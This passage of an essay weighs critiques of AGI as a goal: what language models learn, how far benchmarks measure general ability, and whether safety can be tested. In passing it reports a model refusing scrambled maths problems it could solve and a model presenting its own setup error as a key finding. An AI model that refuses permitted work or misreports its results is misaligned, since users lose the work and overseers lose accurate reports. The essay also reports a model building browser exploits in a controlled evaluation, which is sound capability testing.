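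They could also point out that judging progress from the top down requires a goal to judge it against. Bender and Koller called humanlike language understanding a "grand challenge" of AI and thought that large language models might turn out to be important components of a solution, but they objected to treating the models as nearly there. By 2026 Bender was using "AI" partly as the name of an ideology, the belief that automating intelligence is possible and valuable, and was urging scholars to resist it. The octopus argument doesn't support that later position. If the argument works, it gives researchers a reason to doubt that predicting more text will lead to humanlike understanding, and someone who still wants to reach that goal can respond by adding cameras, robots or human teachers.

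## What experiments show about what language models learn

In 2020 Bender and Koller called it a very interesting question what exactly BERT and similar models learn about meaning. Researchers have since run many experiments on this question, and people on both sides tend to read too much into the results. An experiment could support any of three claims. The first is that a language model contains an internal model of some subject, meaning internal states that match the facts about that subject and affect what the language model writes. The second is that the language model uses this internal model reliably, even on problems that look unfamiliar. The third is that the language model has communicative intent, meaning that it wants to convey something or bring something about by writing. By late 2026 there was strong evidence of internal models in some subjects, good but patchy evidence of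 reliable use, and almost no evidence of communicative intent.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. The training data didn't specify that there was a board, that the words stood for squares, or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without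 any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They recorded the numbers that pass between its layers and trained a much smaller network, called a "probe", to predict from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got 26% wrong when applied to an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

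A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal state until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal, so if the alteration had had no effect, the network would have averaged 2.68 errors per position, counting legal moves it missed and illegal ones it included. Othello-GPT averaged 0.12. It did equally well on positions that can't arise in a real game, even though its training data contained nothing like them.

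In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues report a simpler code in the same network. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and the researchers could change its representation of the board simply by adding vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, cites Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that tracks a changing state of affairs.

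Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello. They found that the models' internal states aligned closely with one another, and they offer this result as a counter-example to Bender and Koller. But all the models learned from move lists, so the alignment shows that they found the same structure, not that any of them could recognise a board.

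Bender and Koller had already argued in 2020, before the Othello experiments, that a network's internal states do not qualify as standing meanings because they lack interpretations. In the experiments, the interpretation did come from the researchers, who trained the probe on real board positions. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves and rules together determine the board exactly, and no move is vague, sarcastic or mistaken, as English sentences often are. The experiments refute the idea that a system trained to predict the next item can only store surface correlations, but they do not show how much such a system can learn about the world from English text.

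### Colours, compass points and cities

Colour words make a good test because scientists can compare them with CIELAB, a map of colours in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this map with the way BERT and two similar text-only models represent 18 common colour words. When the words appeared in sentences, the rank correlation for BERT was at most about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. This modest correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it wasn't chance. They also looked for a linear formula that converts a word's representation into a position on the map. BERT scored about 0.75 by this measure, but fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored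 0.72. Most of what the models had learned about colour was therefore available from basic facts about which words occur together.

Someone could know from reading that "left" and "right" are opposites without knowing which side is which. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked how much help a language model would need to learn this. They wrote out small worlds as grids of zeros with a single 1, and gave GPT-3 labelled examples, such as a grid with a 1 in the top right corner and the label "northeast". Then they tested it on directions that weren't in the examples. For compass directions, GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time, and one of its top three answers was right 60% of the time. Random guessing among the eight directions would be right 13% of the time, and the smaller GPT-2 models did little better than that.

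GPT-3 might have read similar grids on the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If "north" now points east, "south" must point west. GPT-3 got 29% right, about the same as before, but only 8% when the researchers assigned the labels at random. Its accuracy was low, but the pattern is difficult to explain unless GPT-3 had learned from text how the directions relate to each other. This partly supports Bender and Koller, because the examples supplied a link that the text had not. It also suggests that the missing link may be quite small, since a handful of examples can connect a whole set of words to a world if the model already has the relations between the words, although these "worlds" were themselves made of text.

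*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports a similar tendency on a larger scale: as language models and computer vision models grow, their internal geometries seem to become more alike. But evidence from reading a model's internal state alone deserves less weight. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the rough coordinates of places from the internal states of Llama 2 and called such representations basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other, so no network processes the place name.

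| What the probe reads | Variation in latitude / longitude explained | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the vectors for the words in the name | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| Fixed vector for the right Wikipedia entry | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

Some words track longitude. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities. A probe can use such associations to put a city on roughly the right continent without anything resembling a map. Much of Llama's advantage came from placing cities in the right country, and it was only modestly better at placing them within countries.

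Barenholtz obtained similar results for probes said to detect pain and emotion in language models. He does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, and his argument does not cover experiments that alter a model's internal state. His criticism therefore weakens many probing results, but not the main Othello result, in which changing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves.

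### Interventions on a large model, and a failure with planets

Anthropic's researchers published interventions of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized commercial model, in 2025. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, they gave it the words "the opposite of small is" and replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". The model then answered "little" instead of "large". When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it internally identified Texas, which the question doesn't mention, before answering Austin. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, it had chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" before it began the second line. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that large models plan implicitly, and this is fairly direct evidence that they were right. Because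 the researchers chose the prompts, the results show that such steps occur but not how often.

A model can predict data accurately without learning what produces the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a network trained on orbits, which predicted the planets' paths very well. Johannes Kepler could do that in the seventeenth century by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, a law that also covers tides and falling apples. To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, the researchers gave it a little information about forces and examined how it extrapolated. The formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense.

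This matters for generality because, in the same study, models that came closer to the true mechanism also did better when the researchers trained them for new tasks that depend on it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 with 20 billion items of training data. It examines "inductive biases", the kinds of pattern that a network's design makes it likely to learn, as a possible cause. If they are the cause, a better design might fix the problem without any change in the data. These were small networks trained only on orbits, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model trained on physics textbooks could use Newton's law.

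### Small changes to a problem

A language model with a good internal model can still fail to use it. Researchers usually test this by changing a problem in a way that shouldn't affect how it is solved. In GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues varied school arithmetic problems and sometimes added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. A problem about counting kiwis might mention that five of them were smaller than average, and a model would subtract five. One such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to the summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). A child who understood the question would ignore the size of the kiwis, so many people took the result as proof that the models only matched patterns.

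Newer models are much steadier. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when names or numbers changed, and only 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. This result isn't directly comparable to the 65% figure, because changing a name is a milder test than adding a misleading clause. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes in the middle of a worked solution and had models continue from there. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B, lost more than half their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost 7%. The older GPT-4o mini used the wrong number in the next step.

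*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It rewrites problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or alternating the letters of two problems. The prompt explained how to undo the change where necessary, and a person could do so with pen and paper. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, but models with publicly available weights lost up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so its score is a poor measure of its reasoning. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

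Even the strong models had odd weaknesses. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. A person who could read the first layout could also read the second, if a bit more slowly. The weakness probably comes from how the model takes in text, as a sequence of chunks of several letters, and has little to do with mathematics. It still makes the model less reliable, because users would have had no reason to expect it.

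Long tasks are another weak point. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model predicts in words what a web page will do after a click, so that an agent can compare several actions before choosing one. These agents do considerably better than agents that simply react, but accuracy falls a good deal as the chain of predictions gets longer. If each prediction had a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, a chain of 20 would be entirely right only 36% of the time. In Yuan and Søgaard's Othello models, errors grew even faster than they would if mistakes were independent. After training on all the available championship games, the models had an error rate of about 4% to 6% when producing a single legal move, but 22% to 28% when producing two in a row.

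*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) sums up the literature by describing language models as often reactive rather than truly predictive. Most of the failures it cites as evidence date from 2023 and 2024, and on many of the simpler tests, scores now differ more between old and new models than between the original and altered problems. The critics were right about the models they tested, but it was a mistake to treat those failures as a permanent feature of anything that learns by prediction.

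### Communicative intent

Planning to end a line with "rabbit" is a kind of intention, but communicative intent is the intention to affect a listener. The closest experiment so far is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they put a random word, such as "bread", into its reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

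The researchers then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and made up explanations of why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. So Claude's answer depends partly on an earlier state that represents what it was about to write, not only on rereading the conversation and judging which words look out of place.

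But representing the next word is very different from wanting someone to believe or do something. The experiment also shows how easily researchers can make Claude claim an intention it never had and give reasons for it, so Claude's statements about what it means are rather poor evidence of intent. A better test might check whether a model rephrases when a listener has misunderstood and stops once the listener understands. An agent that asks its user a clarifying question does something similar, but engineers reward agents for finishing tasks, and that reward would encourage clarifying questions whether or not there was any intent behind them.

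### Why the octopus no longer fits

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could learn only from two people's messages. Companies now also train their models on images, people's judgements of the models' answers, and the results of running programs or checking proofs. Whether this training provides grounding in Bender and Koller's sense depends on the kind of data.

Engineers convert a picture into a series of vectors, feed these into the network along with text, and train the network to predict the caption or the answer to a question. A model trained this way can pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could not, and can try to count the jumping dogs in a new picture. Bender and Koller posed the question about dogs for a system whose photographs had no connection with its text. If a model trained on captions succeeds, that is consistent with their argument, because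 captions supply the missing connection.

The case is even clearer for computer programs. Bender and Koller treat a Java program e as having a meaning i, the function that takes its inputs to its outputs, and they define the meaning of the language as a relation

J ⊆ E × I

which contains all such pairs (e, i). When training software runs a program that the model has written and returns the output, it supplies samples of exactly this relation. So by Bender and Koller's own definition, a model can learn at least part of what Java programs mean. They also list computer file systems among the things that people's communicative intents can be about. An agent that deletes a file and then receives a shorter list of files gets evidence about how a command relates to one of those things.

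A proof checker provides much less of a link to the world. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by applying formal rules to strings of symbols, and Bender and Koller don't count a relation between form and some kind of "deep syntax" as meaning. On their account, a model could learn from Lean which statements follow from which without learning what a number is. Piantadosi and Hill would say that knowing what follows from what is a large part of having the concept. Either way, Claude could do much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever Lean leaves out can't be essential for mathematics at that level.

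Only the human judgements bear directly on what people want from an answer, and they are weak evidence. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it may reflect length or tone as much as whether the answer met the person's need. Developers can get more information from feedback by scoring each step of a solution separately, which *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls process supervision. These scores help a model learn where a solution went wrong, but they add little about what the person asking was trying to achieve.

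The critics can therefore answer that their concession always depended on how far the extra data represents communicative intent, and that a compiler's output doesn't represent anyone's intent in speaking English. By the 2020 standard, the systems of 2026 are partly grounded, with a good deal of grounding for programs and photographs but little for conversation. Bender's more recent view is that communication is a joint activity between people, which no data set could provide. The systems have no grounding by that standard, but the objection is then no longer about training data, and experiments on what models have learned can do little to confirm or refute it.

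### From "language models do not understand" to "AGI is a bad goal"

Even if Bender is right that language models do not understand language, that alone does not make AGI an unsound goal. The argument also requires that AGI depend on understanding in her sense and that the programmes aiming at AGI rely on language models alone.

Most definitions of AGI, including those from OpenAI's charter, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet, don't mention understanding, so a machine could satisfy any of them without communicative intent of its own. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. If she is right, a machine may not need anything like human understanding to be highly capable. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some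 people who ask about AGI really want to know whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. For them the premise may well be true, but the companies' stated goals require neither.

A critic could reply that most jobs involve other people. Clients give vague instructions, and a machine that couldn't recover their intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by understanding, would fail at much economically valuable work. This is a good reply, but it makes understanding something a machine can show by how well it works. A model that usually found out what its clients wanted would understand them to that extent, and whether current models do so can be tested. If instead no performance could ever count as understanding, a machine might meet the charter's definition without understanding anything. "Understanding" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and there doesn't seem to be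 a sense in which language models clearly lack it and AGI clearly needs it.

The premise about relying on language models alone has a similar problem. No leading company relies on a language model in Bender and Koller's narrow sense, one that has learned only by predicting text. Musser notes that current models can also call on other computational modules where they are weak. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes agents that combine a language model with a separate simulator, which predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. It also describes agents in which a single network learns both to predict the world and to act. The companies do depend heavily on language models in the everyday sense, which includes GPT-6 Astra, and a critic may fairly regard the simulators and other modules as additions to a machine that still learned mostly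 from text. But the octopus argument is about language models in the narrow sense.

Even if both premises were true, they would count against the companies' method more than their goal, since Wang and other AGI researchers don't start from text prediction.

The argument about understanding is more useful as a warning about evidence. In 2022 many people concluded from ChatGPT's fluent answers that AGI must be close. Fluency was poor evidence for this, because readers so easily supply meaning themselves. The checked proofs and working programs that lead people to the same conclusion in 2026 are much better evidence, but success at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably is still an uncertain guide to performance on other tasks.

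## Whether general ability can be measured and tested

Nobody can test a machine on every possible task, so any claim that it has general ability is an inference from a sample of tasks. In 2021 Bender and four colleagues argued that the samples researchers were using could not support such an inference. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later argued that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine meant to do everything. The models of 2026 have come close to full marks on several tests that once looked very hard, so it now matters more how much those scores reveal about general ability.

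### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for things you find on a wall, a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that ImageNet and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, make much the same claim as the Sesame Street museum that says it contains everything in the world. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as earlier popular data sets, and one of its creators called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". But its designers took the categories from 12 branches of an English word database, so particular dog breeds sit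 alongside "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi for words such as "wedding" or "spice" would have produced very different pictures. A high score on ImageNet is therefore rather weak evidence of how well a system would recognize objects in an Indian kitchen.

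GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped some for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or existing systems already doing too well. The remaining tasks were judgements about single English sentences or pairs of sentences. None tested the use of context to work out what a speaker means (pragmatics), although this is a large part of understanding language.

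Raji and colleagues argue that this problem has no remedy. Any data set is finite, and particular people made it in a particular place for their own reasons, whereas general ability covers an open-ended range of situations. Making the data set larger would not change this. A finite sample can be enough when there is a population list to draw from. A pollster can estimate the views of fifty million voters by asking a thousand, if she picks them at random from a nearly complete list. But nobody has a list of all the things people do with sight or language, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them.

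Without such a list, a test designer could still choose tasks based on a theory of the ability being tested, as Raji and colleagues say one would expect of a real test of general ability. The ten-ability score for AGI does this, but its theory describes how abilities are related in people, and they may be related quite differently in a machine.

These objections apply to benchmarks of general ability, not to benchmarks as such. American funders introduced shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s partly to counter hype, because a common data set and a neutral referee showed whether a system worked. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to go back to measuring specific jobs. They also recognise that ImageNet made the rise of deep learning possible and that BERT's success was first demonstrated on GLUE. Evidently, even a poor measure of general ability can guide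 useful research for some years.

### What a single test item shows

"Construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. GLUE includes items in which a system has to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In an invented item of this kind, the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" and the second is "Nobody is playing music." The second contradicts the first, and a person works this out by knowing that playing a guitar is playing music.

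A program can find the right answer without using the first sentence. The people paid to write such items often made a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody", so that word is a clue to the answer. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a program that was given only the second sentence of each pair. It got about 53% right on the data set behind one of GLUE's tasks, where guessing would get about a third. Changing the first sentence to "Everyone on the street corner is standing in silence" would expose the problem. The second sentence would then more or less follow from the first, but the program would still answer "contradiction". Its score is perfectly repeatable because it gives the same answer every time, but the score doesn't measure what the test's name suggests.

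If a better system passes both versions, along with thousands of similar pairs, that shows it can draw short inferences in English. Calling this "language understanding" is a broader claim, and Microsoft made a much broader one in January 2021, when it described beating the human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI". Each of these broader claims needs its own evidence, which more test items of the same kind can't provide.

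Averaging scores across tasks makes general ability even harder to measure, because tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. The mushroom picker learns very little from a system's average accuracy over the two tasks.

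### Three senses of generality

Raji and colleagues explicitly excluded AGI and discussed only claims about general vision or language ability. In her 2026 article, Bender extends the criticism to AGI by distinguishing three senses of generality, which she takes from a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. That paper also describes six traps for researchers who make AGI their goal.

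In the first sense, a system is general if it works beyond the examples its developers used, like a spam filter that catches next month's spam. In the second sense, a method is general if engineers can train it for many different tasks, even if each trained system does only one. For example, the same network design can learn to translate in one system and to label photographs in another. In the third sense, a learner is general if it can learn as flexibly as people do.

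Bender faults only the third sense, which she calls "far more problematic". She argues that researchers accepted large or varied benchmarks as substitutes for it, then made unsupported claims to have general approaches to seeing or understanding language. She also thinks that pursuing it harms society. She does not criticize the first two senses, presumably because it is clear what would count as failure. A researcher can test the spam filter on messages that were not in its training data, or train the method on another task and look at the results.

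GPT-6 Astra's generality falls between the second sense and the third. A single trained network works on mathematics, writes software and drafts tax returns, without the user having to train it separately for each. That is more than a reusable method, but less than learning like a person, because Astra needed so much training. Bender writes that the technologies people call AI are "all separate systems", each built for its purpose. This is true of a chess engine and a protein-folding program, but it no longer describes the many things one language model can do. Researchers can test this generality one task at a time. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the third sense, though only within games.

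### Testing a system without a stated scope

Gebru, who wrote the stochastic parrots paper with Bender, also wrote a 2024 *First Monday* paper with Torres. It is mostly about the history of the ideas behind AGI, but it includes an argument about safety. According to the abstract, engineers can evaluate systems built for specific applications by standard principles, but they have no standard for evaluating AGI because it is undefined. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

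The critics argue that testing depends on a stated purpose. Engineers design a bridge using rough estimates of how many lorries will cross it, how strong the wind gets and how long it has to last, and they add a safety margin. A drug company names a disease, a dose and a group of patients before its main trials begin. In both cases, the purpose determines what testers measure and what counts as failure. Testers can't work out either from a goal as broad as "anything a person can do".

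One answer is to test a model on the task it will be used for. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters can test it on discharge letters. Researchers at MIT have done something similar on a large scale, asking people with experience of a job to judge whether a model's work on typical tasks was good enough to use without changes. Fortune (2026) reports that success rates were lower for skilled legal and IT work than for the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance. An employer can act on such a result without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent.

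But companies sell these models for nearly every use at once, and customers don't wait for their own use to be tested. Fortune also mentions two reports that Deloitte produced for government clients in Australia and Canada, both of which contained many fabrications. Doctors may similarly prescribe an approved drug for a disease it was never tested on, but they are trained to weigh the risk and they answer for the result, while a consultant in a hurry may do neither.

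Capability evaluations instead look for a particular dangerous ability, so nobody has to define general ability first. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an openly available model, the task of breaking into the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out which weaknesses they repaired and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can learn from this that they have to deliver fixes faster.

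Such tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the surrounding software can matter. A test can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which leaves open how much harder an attack it could manage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Evaluators seem to be losing some of their ability to set an upper limit on what models can do, at the time they most need to set one.

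The best reply to Gebru and Torres may be that societies already license people for open-ended work. A driving examiner watches someone for under an hour, then licenses them to drive on every road in the country. No medical exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. This works because people are alike in ways examiners can rely on. Someone who can park, merge and stop at a crossing will almost certainly not mistake a painted tunnel for a real one. Models are less predictable. Gemini, for example, scored very differently on the same scrambled text in two layouts. Passing one test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will pass another.

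Licences also cover only certain kinds of work, and new doctors are supervised for years before they handle difficult cases alone. A regulator could treat models the same way, approving them for one kind of work at a time and widening the permission as their record grows. That would come close to what Gebru and Torres ask for, except that the underlying system could still be general. Their argument is strong against releasing a machine as safe for every purpose, but it doesn't show that a general machine can't be tested for the purposes people actually use it for.

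### Judging by examples

Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft avoided benchmarks almost entirely in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had no access to GPT-4's training data and assumed that it might include any published test, so they made up new tasks and judged the answers themselves. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, and for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The unicorn was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 hadn't copied the drawing, they removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which it did, placing it on the head. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

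The unicorn was a clever test, and deleting the horn was a sensible control. But Bubeck and his colleagues chose which tasks to try and which answers to print, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because that version of GPT-4 was never public. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. A striking example proves that a model can do something once, which is worth knowing when most people think it impossible, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds or what it fails at.

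Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used much the same method three years later. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and on the first attempt it made a video with a twist ending. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and his verdict is "almost". He calls the model "jagged" because it is expert at many things but well behind people in parts of others. He also finds the gaps harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors. Judging by examples doesn't work for such gaps. Someone has to look for a subtle weakness in, say, planning an experiment, because an impressive video can't reveal it.

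### A nearly solved benchmark and ordinary office work

FrontierMath was a serious attempt to avoid the faults of older benchmarks. Epoch AI had mathematicians write original problems and kept most of them private, so that models could not have seen the answers. When the benchmark appeared in late 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part.

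That score meant something. In the same autumn AI models settled famous open problems, which no benchmark could have contained and whose proofs a computer has checked. Within mathematics, then, a finite set of problems turned out to be quite a good guide to ability well beyond it, and Raji and colleagues' argument looks too sweeping if it rules this out. It holds up better when someone treats the score as evidence about everything else. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Astra's result on Epoch's combined index:

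| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 (a record) | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Anyone choosing a model to write software from the overall column would have picked the wrong one, which is Wagstaff's point about mushrooms again.

Epoch then tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first run, in October, in an earlier *Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no help. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that each met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work, and that every piece of work would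 have been rejected or sent back for revision.

In one of the failures, Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. A mathematics benchmark would not have revealed this mistake, because someone else has already set up the problems correctly.

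Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two of the Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

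The 17-point gap is good evidence that the index leaves out something that matters at work, but the exact figure is not reliable. If the November run was about the size of the October one, each task accounts for roughly nine points of the average, and two or three tasks could have produced the whole difference. The work also comes from one small research organisation. The consultancy SemiAnalysis got the opposite order from GDPx, its own benchmark of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering.

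Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced *GDPx* (2026) as a measure of "general agentic capabilities". It covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere. They at least explain their choice, which most designers of general benchmarks have not done. But with a different guess about revenue, they would have chosen different fields, and a different model might have scored highest.

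Epoch's study is a measurement of much the kind that Raji and colleagues recommended. It tests models on particular tasks, in the setting where people do them, and marks the work to the standard people have to meet. Fable's average rose from 65% to about 82% between the two runs, if they are comparable, and Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. The critics are right that benchmark scores exaggerated how much office work the models could take over, but anyone who concluded that the ability wasn't coming would have been badly misled.

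### Horses, babies and card games

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who calls AI an "alien intelligence", thinks researchers still lack good ways to measure what machines can do. She told Quanta Magazine in August 2026 that they should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and she proposed six principles for better assessment. Those psychologists can't ask their subjects to explain themselves either, and they have learned to distrust a correct answer until they know how the subject reached it.

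Mitchell gives the cautionary example of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. His owner sincerely believed in him, and more sums of the same sort would only have made Hans seem more capable. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst instead varied the conditions. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and failed when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. He had been watching for the slight movement people made when he reached the right number.

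Research on babies offers a similar lesson. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet show in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, which looked like an early moral sense. Another group noticed that the climber also bounced at the top whenever it was helped. When they moved the bouncing to the other scene, the infants preferred the character that pushed the climber down.

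For a language model, this means thinking of the most mundane explanation for a success and designing a test that would expose it. Gururangan's program did that for pairs of sentences. Epoch did it with Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and plans many moves ahead. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The game is nearly a decade old and the models can draw on a lot of information about it, so the researchers also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Its success can't all come from what people had written about the first game, but it still falls well short of the best human players, who win about 95% of the time.

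## Whether learning from data can reach the goal

A goal may be unsound because nobody can reach it. Many arguments that AGI is out of reach start from what current models get wrong, so a better model can overturn them. In December 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published a mathematical argument that would also hold for every future model, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that getting humanlike behaviour by learning from data, the usual way of trying to build a thinking machine, is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They don't claim that such a machine is impossible in principle, because they think it is useful to treat human cognition as a form of computation.

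### The intractability theorem

A problem is "tractable" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n¹⁰, and "intractable" otherwise.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw samples of human behaviour at will. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is what a person did in it. For example, s might be a conversation so far and b the next remark. The samples come from a probability distribution D. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

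Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

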